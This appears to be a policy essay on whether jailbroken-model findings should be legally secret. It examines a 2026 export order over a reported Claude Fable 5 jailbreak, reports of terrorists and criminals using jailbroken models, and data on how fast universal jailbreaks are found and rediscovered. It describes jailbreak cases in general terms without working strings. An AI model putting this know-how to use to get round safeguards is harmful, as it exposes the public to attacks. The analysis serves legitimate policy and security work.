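Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java applications use to keep logs. According to Beraud (2024), the US standards agency NIST gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale when it was discovered in December 2021.

Anthropic gives three examples in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak therefore provides a capability gain, so the assessor also considers the other axes, and the rating is more severe than in the third example. That example is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering the other axes. The model does essentially the same thing each time, but the rating changes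 because attackers now have other tools that can find the flaw.

The flaw is still just as dangerous to a company that never repaired it. CVSS rates the flaw, while the CJS scale rates what the jailbroken model adds.

Suppose a born-secret rule had covered the jailbreak in 2021. It is hard to say whether the restriction should have ended when the first scanner could detect Log4Shell, when most scanners could, or when a free one could. If the restriction lapsed automatically, two careful people could disagree about whether they were allowed to discuss the jailbreak. If it lasted until an official lifted it, as it does for Restricted Data, everyone would know whether they could discuss it, but harmless findings could stay secret for years, as the Air Force's radar-absorbing tiles did.

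A supporter could reply that this problem is about when to end secrecy, and that the finder only needs to know whether the finding is restricted on the day of discovery. That is fair when danger falls over time, because the worst result is that some information stays secret too long, but it doesn't help when a finding starts out harmless and becomes dangerous later.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a common phrase, added to almost any request, reliably gets a model past its safeguards. A definition by effect would restrict the phrase, even if it had appeared in a novel long before the model existed and became a jailbreak only when the developer trained the model. The novelist couldn't know this, because only people who tried the phrase on the model, or the developer looking through its records, could find out. The government couldn't warn the public without publishing the phrase. Once the developer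 repaired the model, the phrase would no longer be a jailbreak.

The "reason to believe" condition in the nuclear law would protect the novelist, and a jailbreak law could include it too. But people would then risk punishment only after they learned what the sentence did, so for them the secrecy would begin at that point rather than when someone wrote the sentence.

**A string that works on only one model version** is easier to classify when it is found, because the finder can know that it worked on the version they tried. But models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit led by Gleave, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two of four leading models had withstood its attacks, while it had broken each of the others for under $300. A law would have to say whether success on one model is enough to restrict a string.

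The definition would also have to account for repairs. After the June export order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the restriction ended with the repair, a finder who wanted to publish would have to attack the model again to check that the repair worked. If it continued, more and more strings would stay secret even though they worked only on old copies of open-weight models.

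A researcher might explain in general terms why a type of safeguard fails without giving an example of a jailbreak string. Whether this explanation is restricted depends on whether the law covers techniques as well as strings. Its danger depends on the reader, since an expert may be able to turn it into a working string in an afternoon, while a beginner may get nowhere. The researcher can't be sure how useful the explanation is without building a string from it, which a cautious researcher would want to avoid. As AI systems get better at this kind of work, beginners will need less skill, so an old, unchanged article could become restricted.

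Some jailbreaks only unlock content that is unlikely to hurt anyone, because some safeguards block low-risk requests, such as those inside Anthropic's safety margin. Anthropic also doesn't object to people getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model, because it publishes them itself. A rule against anything that reliably breaks a safeguard could cover a jailbreak for low-risk requests, while a rule based on harm would leave it out. The dispute over the Amazon report that led to the export order was partly about this question.

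But the finder sees only the answers to the requests they tried. The same method might unlock something worse, and they can't find out without asking for it. For example, while the UK AI Security Institute was extending its Fable 5 jailbreak from single questions to longer tasks, the finding could have become restricted without a clear moment when it changed.

**A jailbreak can become dangerous when a stronger model comes out.** A jailbreak for a weak model may give attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere, so a rule based on harm would not restrict it at creation, and the finder could lawfully publish it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its more capable successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under a born-secret rule, the release of the new model could make the public text secret, and everyone with a saved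 copy would hold restricted material without having done anything. The developer is best placed to know, because it can test old jailbreaks on the new model before release. In this case, requiring developers to run those tests would be much more useful than restricting the public.

If an AI system generated a universal jailbreak, the string would be restricted as soon as the system produced it, possibly before any person had read it. CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses AI attackers trained to find jailbreaks, and jailbreaks found on small open models that also worked on frontier systems. Automated attackers usually record their successes, so the operator may learn quickly that the string works, though the record is only as reliable as the grader. But an operator who tested it only on a small model wouldn't know that it also worked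 on a much more powerful one. Meanwhile, the string might sit in a log file with thousands of failures, and copying the file to a contractor could count as disclosing it.

### Whether a narrower rule would still be automatic

A supporter can accept most of these problems and limit the rule to the most severe findings in named domains, such as hacking and biological weapons. Someone who has watched a leading model give expert help with one prohibited task after another doesn't need a severity scale to know that the finding is serious. Many laws with unclear boundaries still work for obvious cases, although vagueness may be a constitutional defect in a law that restricts speech. Naming the domains also helps, because finders know what they asked the model about. The reporting system already has separate channels for weapons-related and hacking jailbreaks.

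This version is much better than a rule covering everything that breaks a safeguard. It would exclude harmless content, and probably most strings that nobody has tested seriously. But experienced people still disagree about severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, and that developers contest its severity ratings. The finder may also have tested the jailbreak in only one domain. A person who used it to write malware might not know that it also worked for biology, and might avoid checking so as not to fall under the law.

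Severity is harder to measure in some domains than others. A tester can run malware on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but nobody can safely follow a model's instructions for a biological weapon to check whether they are correct. The CJS scale doesn't cover this, so Congress would need another scale for biology.

The rule would still be automatic if it bound finders based on what they had seen, without anyone else's decision, but not if it relied on the discretionary part of the CJS scale. A finder can't know that assessors will raise a rating from High to Critical, so the restriction would begin with the assessors' decision. If the assessors worked for the government, this would be ordinary classification by officials, even if legislators called it "born secret" in the statute.

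The restriction could instead start when a test confirms the jailbreak. A government laboratory could run the jailbreak against a fixed set of tasks, have people check the answers and notify the finder of the result. The finder would then know exactly which string was restricted and on which models it had worked. This would solve most of the problem of notice, but the finder would be free to post the jailbreak until the result arrived, which automatic secrecy was supposed to prevent. Congress could prevent it by making people submit their findings before publication, but that would be prepublication review, and people would still need to know which findings they had to submit.

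Finders could instead run an official test, and the law could bind them as soon as the result was positive. This rule would apply without an official's decision, but only from the time of the test, not from when the jailbreak was created. It would also require the government to publish the test. Developers could then train their models to refuse the listed tasks and leave similar ones unprotected. MLCommons keeps the attacks in its benchmark secret to protect the benchmark's integrity against a similar problem. A finder could also avoid the restriction by never running the test, unless the law required testing by anyone who suspected they had found a jailbreak.

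## The 2026 export order set off by a reported jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government decided that a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 threatened national security, although no official test or agreed severity scale for jailbreaks existed. About a day after hearing of the jailbreak, officials issued an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone.

### From release to shutdown

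On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners in Project Glasswing. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with officials and received their approval to release it.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The two had also disagreed about who could use an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected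 one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the controls.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak that week and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

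An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Politico, 2026) cites a White House official who said that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

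The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

### What the order restricted

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees.

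Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. He relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second, in the department's own regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

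Both powers apply to exports, and using a chatbot probably isn't one. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department didn't already have it.

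The deemed-export rules cover only a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The government could point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy, but the essay finds this argument unconvincing because potential access is not a release under the regulations. The regulations also exempt object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

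The military-intelligence rule is also an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner in every country.

The licence requirement applied to the models. It did not stop Amazon, Anthropic or anyone else from describing the jailbreak.

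### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to do a security review but helped when they made an everyday request of the kind defenders make. The researchers had to do part of the work by hand.

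Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that helps them find flaws, repair them and check the repairs. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her, and she publicly opposed the order.

Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the other models were publicly available, so anyone with the report could have checked the result.

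Security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The letter had about 100 signatories by June 15, from companies including Google, Nvidia and Adobe (Kahn, *'Fix this code'*, 2026), and nearly 150 the next day (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving. They also asked for open rule-making and for time to fix problems before the government enforced its rules.

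Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is weak evidence of what Amazon had found. It is still good evidence of what defenders needed and what other models could do.

The government's supporters described a much more serious flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) likewise reported that the workaround opened up Mythos's full abilities, but gave no example of an attack it made possible. Stamos disagreed. He told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such findings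 into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This helps explain why Anthropic's comparisons failed to persuade the government. Anthropic was judging the answers the jailbreak had produced, while officials were worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. Their worry was a good reason to test urgently whether the same request could unlock anything worse, but it was not evidence that the request could. The public evidence suggests that this jailbreak gave attackers little or no capability gain.

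This jailbreak would probably have received the lowest rating on Anthropic's later draft severity scale, though officials might have scored it differently. But in June the two sides had no common scale, and the government treated a narrow finding as an emergency that could not wait until the next day.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks also said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. The government issued the order "reluctantly", according to Sacks's account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Another source said the company had dismissed the government's concerns.

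A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything and said the first call contained no details, only a demand to take the model down within 90 minutes. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

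Both accounts are consistent with Amodei declining to withdraw the model by the deadline, and Politico reported that he made no commitment to do so. Whether he also refused to repair it depends on what people said in private calls. Amazon could have helped settle this, but its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

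Officials have also given different reasons for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Sacks blamed the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor's source mentioned a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

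In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department assessed models. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it didn't need to.

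### How the controls ended

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never decided whether using the model was an export.

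The government first relaxed the order on June 26, when a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government trusted the people who would use it.

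Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company also reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

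The repair made Fable 5 less useful for routine coding and debugging, because the classifier flagged more harmless requests, which then went to the older Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but she was right that trying to fix it would make the model less useful. Anthropic's figures don't show how much less useful it became, because the company didn't say how many harmless requests the classifier blocked.

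Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote Lutnick's warning that the department could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told the House committee that other companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with its voluntary system for reviewing new models.

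### Controlling the model and controlling the words

Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. It publicly described the jailbreak in general terms in its statement that night, and by June 15 Fortune had printed the key words of the request in a headline. Moussouris joked about putting those words on a T-shirt, as protesters had done with encryption code in the 1990s.

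The government did not try to stop any of this, so the episode does not show secrecy failing. But it is hard to see how a secrecy law could have worked here, since programmers type similar requests every day. The publicity probably did little harm, because nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 at the time and other public models gave the same help without a jailbreak.

A born-secret rule limited to universal jailbreaks should not have covered this one. But officials who believed that it unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities might have insisted that the rule applied. Anthropic would then have needed permission to show Moussouris the report, and the public would have lost its only independent account of what Amazon found. The government could have presented the jailbreak as grave, and no outside expert would have been free to disagree.

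The order also shows how restrictions on foreigners can hinder a repair. For 18 days, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to work with Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the company was trying to improve. Neither side has said whether this delayed the new classifier.

The evidence is much less informative about universal jailbreaks, because nobody had found one for Fable 5. Anthropic and Moussouris discussed the request openly because they thought it was harmless. If it had unlocked expert help with attacks on power grids, they would have had good reason to keep it quiet. A long or unusual string would also have been much harder for a journalist or an attacker to guess. How quickly this technique reached the press is therefore a poor guide to how long a more dangerous one would stay secret.

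A shutdown could be well justified if a universal jailbreak were spreading and the developer had no repair ready. It would work only for models that run on servers the developer or its partners control, not for open-weight ones. The repair might also take longer than Anthropic's did, because Anthropic had to block one known request, whereas a universal jailbreak might come from a technique that can produce many different strings. A classifier trained on a few of those strings could miss the rest.

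## How much harm secrecy would prevent, and for how long

The jailbreak that led to the June export order gave attackers little they could not get from other models. A universal jailbreak of a leading model could give them much more. Keeping it secret would prevent harm if attackers would gain from it and would not soon find it, or an equally good one, themselves.

### Who already uses jailbroken models

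The reports about Boko Haram come from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. They said both factions of the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other commercial models to work on explosives, troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Each faction had a special unit to run its AI systems. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives visited one faction's camps to train commanders, including in jailbreaking.

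Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, so much of the testimony probably concerns models that developers have since replaced. Juelich did not test whether the same tricks would work on the latest safeguards, measure exactly how much AI had improved the group's abilities, or claim that any of its attacks would have been impossible without AI. The former members did describe practical gains, such as stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But some of their questions were general enough that a model might answer them without a jailbreak, and ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that users had got past "some safeguards".

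The study is good evidence that an organised group will invest in learning to jailbreak. It is weaker evidence for secrecy, because people in the camps learned the skill through personal training. A US law could have slowed its spread only if the trainers had learned from people whom the law would have silenced.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim about Russian cybercriminals probably refers to work by Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Cato CTRL's finding that a Russian-speaking criminal posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude in March 2026 and by June was marketing a hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models. American law would have been hard to enforce against an anonymous author on a Russian-language forum.

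Google has found underground services that claim to run their own AI models but pass requests to jailbroken commercial ones. Their customers never need to see the jailbreak, and the seller has good reason to hide it from competitors and from the model's developer, who would block it. A jailbreak that only one criminal knows can therefore help many others, and a secrecy law would do nothing to stop this.

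Hackers who write their own prompts also seem to get past safeguards. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and got past the safeguards easily. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attacker who used a jailbroken agent from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

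Not every report of AI misuse involves a jailbreak. In early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in 55 countries, according to Amazon research described in Security Affairs' *AI-powered campaign compromises 600 FortiGate systems worldwide*. Some of the help such a campaign needs is ordinary programming, which AI developers have no reason to block.

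### What a jailbreak adds

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic judges the added danger by how much AI increased an attack's speed, scale and depth. In one case, criminals used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also found that a political activist, several criminals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against multiple victims that, a year earlier, would have required many skilled people.

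These cases show what AI can add to an attack, but not what a jailbreak adds. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, gave no overall figures on misuse. All the hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, so the cases are also poor evidence of what a universal jailbreak of its strongest models would do.

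Evaluators have some evidence about both what the model can do without its safeguards and the best help available elsewhere, which together determine capability gain.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers' universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An attacker with such a jailbreak therefore loses very little of the model's ability. In a separate experiment, the institute asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for work with viruses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. A novice would still need materials and laboratory skill to carry out the protocol, but the result suggests that a jailbreak could give them real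 help with biology if the safeguards would otherwise have blocked it.

Open-weight models are improving quickly, at least at hacking. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Keeping a jailbreak of the best hosted model secret may therefore limit access to its hacking ability for only about half a year after its release, until anyone can download a model that hacks about as well. Each new leading model widens the gap again, so secrecy could still help with each one, but for a limited time.

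OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because serious hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the model would do the task worse and the attacker's costs would grow exponentially, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The first premise is therefore plausible for universal jailbreaks of the most capable hosted models, especially in biology and advanced hacking. It is doubtful for most jailbreaks criminals have used so far, because those gave access to weaker models or to help that was already easy to get.

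### How hard universal jailbreaks are to find

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. In tests of biological misuse, an expert used a publicly known flaw to break one leading model in 10 minutes. Breaking another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack.

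The subject of the request matters too, because developers concentrate their safeguards on the most dangerous subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) compares five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that models resisted attacks better when developers had put more work into safeguards, but that more capable models were hardly any better at this.

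AISI's results from 2026, such as the six hours it needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5, are similar. According to the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, and found some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

In three tests Anthropic reported, attackers spent between 74 and more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. These hours aren't directly comparable with AISI's, because the tests covered different safeguards and subjects. A specialist team may also achieve more in a few days than many people of mixed ability achieve in a thousand hours combined. Together the results suggest that ordinary attackers could find few universal jailbreaks in the best-defended models, but that experts can sometimes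 find one quickly.

Other models have many more jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds for two of four models. Anyone who knew the public techniques behind those jailbreaks could have tried combining them in the same ways.

Automation is making universal jailbreaks easier to find, for attackers and defenders alike. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates them even against the best-defended systems. To make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching for them in GPT-5.6. Its safeguards have since improved. In its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, the later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

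Secrecy would leave attackers to find a jailbreak themselves, which takes a few hours or days of expert work. An intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group could do that work, but many people who can paste a text into a chatbot could not. Secrecy therefore protects mainly against unskilled attackers, who are less dangerous individually but far more numerous.

### Independent rediscovery

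Governments face a similar question when they keep a software flaw secret so that they can use it for spying. The secrecy protects nobody else if a hostile government or a criminal soon finds the same flaw. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often this happens. RAND, a research organisation, examined a private collection of exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers, and concluded that outsiders rediscovered few of those flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of reported flaws in widely used software and estimated a considerably higher rate.

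The two studies counted different sets of flaws. People had chosen the flaws in RAND's collection partly because they hoped to keep using them, while the public records contained flaws that someone had already reported. Neither study measured jailbreaks, but their disagreement is a reason not to assume that one rate applies to every kind of flaw.

A simple calculation shows why the time until repair matters so much. **This example is illustrative, and its rate is an assumption.** Suppose attackers find a particular jailbreak independently at a constant rate of 0.10 a month. The chance that they find it within *t* months is then:

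*chance = 1 − exp(−0.10t)*

If the developer repairs the flaw after *t* months, this is also the chance that an attacker finds it before the repair. Under the same assumption, dividing that chance by 0.10 gives the average number of months that secrecy keeps the jailbreak from attackers, counting only the months before the repair.

| Time until repair | Chance that an attacker finds it first | Average protection from secrecy |
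|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 5% | 0.5 months |
| Six months | 45% | 4.5 months |
| 24 months | 91% | 9.1 months |

If the repair takes two weeks, the jailbreak will almost certainly stay secret until then, but secrecy will prevent only two weeks of attacks. If the repair takes two years, the jailbreak will probably get out first, but secrecy will still prevent much more harm because attackers will go without the jailbreak for about nine months on average. Even if the developer never repairs the flaw, the average protection cannot exceed 10 months, or five if attackers search twice as effectively.

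The real rate probably changes over time. It should rise as automated searching gets cheaper, and it may jump when someone publishes a related technique. The formula also counts only the first attacker to succeed. Publication gives a jailbreak to everyone at once, whereas an attacker who rediscovers it may keep it private, so secrecy can still reduce attacks after the first rediscovery. Services that resell jailbroken models weaken this advantage.

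### One jailbreak or fifty

Attackers rarely need one particular jailbreak, because a chatbot may have many weaknesses and any universal jailbreak is enough. Someone breaking into a computer, by contrast, may have to find the flaw in the program it runs.

**In a second illustrative example, suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding any given jailbreak in a month.** If the model has only one and a researcher publishes it, the chance that attackers have a working jailbreak is 100%. If the researcher withholds it, the chance that month is 2%. Now suppose the model has fifty, and attackers are equally likely to find each one, independently of the others. Even if researchers withhold all fifty, the chance that attackers find at least one is:

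*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%*

In the first month, secrecy would reduce the risk by 98 percentage points if there were one jailbreak, but by only 36 if there were fifty. After six months, the attackers' chance of success would be about 11% with one jailbreak and more than 99% with fifty. Repairing one of the fifty would lower their chance in the first month only from 64% to about 63%.

Real jailbreaks are not fully independent. The tens to hundreds that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention came from a limited set of techniques, so many may exploit the same weakness. An attacker who fails to find one may then fail to find any, which would make secrecy more useful than the example suggests. One repair might also remove dozens of strings. But attackers already knew the techniques, so 2% a month may be far too low for those models.

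Secrecy therefore works best for models that are already well defended, with only one or two universal jailbreaks left. If a model has hundreds, better safeguards would protect the public much more than a law against disclosing jailbreaks.

Both examples compare secrecy with immediate publication, so they overstate what a law would add. AISI already withholds its methods, and people who report weapons-related jailbreaks through the Anthropic and OpenAI reward programmes have signed non-disclosure agreements. A law would change the outcome only when the finder is subject to it and would otherwise publish.

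### Hosted models, slow repairs and open weights

For a hosted model, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. Within 18 days of the export order, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the reported Fable 5 technique. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests the fix. In such cases secrecy matters a great deal for a few days or weeks, so an embargo of that length would protect nearly as well as a permanent restriction.

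Developers disagree about how often repairs are this quick. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws. If AISI was right about GPT-5.6, for example, some techniques will still work after a developer blocks any one string.

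The case for secrecy is strongest when a technique gets dangerous help from a hosted model, the developer has no repair ready, and no other tool offers the same help. Even then, the protection ends when someone rediscovers the technique or a comparable model becomes available. If an open-weight model matched the hosted model's hacking ability in six months, secrecy would protect people for about four and a half months on average, the same as if a repair took six months. In biology, a substitute might take longer to appear, which would make secrecy more useful.

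Nobody can recall open-weight models or repair the copies in use, but even permanent secrecy about their jailbreaks would probably prevent little harm. People who have the weights don't need a jailbreak because, as AISI points out, they can cheaply remove the model's refusal training with basic techniques and switch off any separate monitoring. Where testers did use jailbreaks, Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

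Keeping the string secret may still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to modify the model, or who use it through someone else's service. But in the first example, attackers have a 91% chance of finding it within two years. Developers can do more before release by removing dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for a jailbreak to unlock. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might restore the missing abilities.

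Delay can still be worth having, as Judge Warren argued about the hydrogen bomb. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning that a dangerous ability exists and attackers being able to use it. Its value depends on what people do with it. For example, a power company will be safer when attackers get the jailbreak if it spent a six-month delay repairing its software, but not if it did nothing.

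## What restriction would do to finding and fixing jailbreaks

Defenders can use a delay only if someone tells them about the flaw and they are free to work on it. Several people usually handle a jailbreak between its discovery and its repair, and a born-secret rule would treat each handover as disclosing a secret. The fourth premise of the case for automatic secrecy is that the rule would prevent more harm than it caused by slowing this work. Suppose, in the rule's favour, that Congress let anyone who found a jailbreak report it to the developer without asking permission.

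### From discovery to repair

Nobody knows in advance who will find a universal jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past eight levels of safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won prizes, and only one passed every level with a clearly universal jailbreak. If Anthropic could have used only people with security clearances, it would have had to guess which of the 339 to clear.

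Many possible finders live abroad. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) told readers they could apply to OpenAI's bounty programme for biological jailbreaks, which accepts researchers worldwide. Anthropic's general bug bounty is open to everyone except people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. A US secrecy law might not reach a researcher in Lahore, who could keep publishing while American colleagues could not. But an American AI company might need permission to discuss the jailbreak with that researcher, for example to ask whether a fix had worked.

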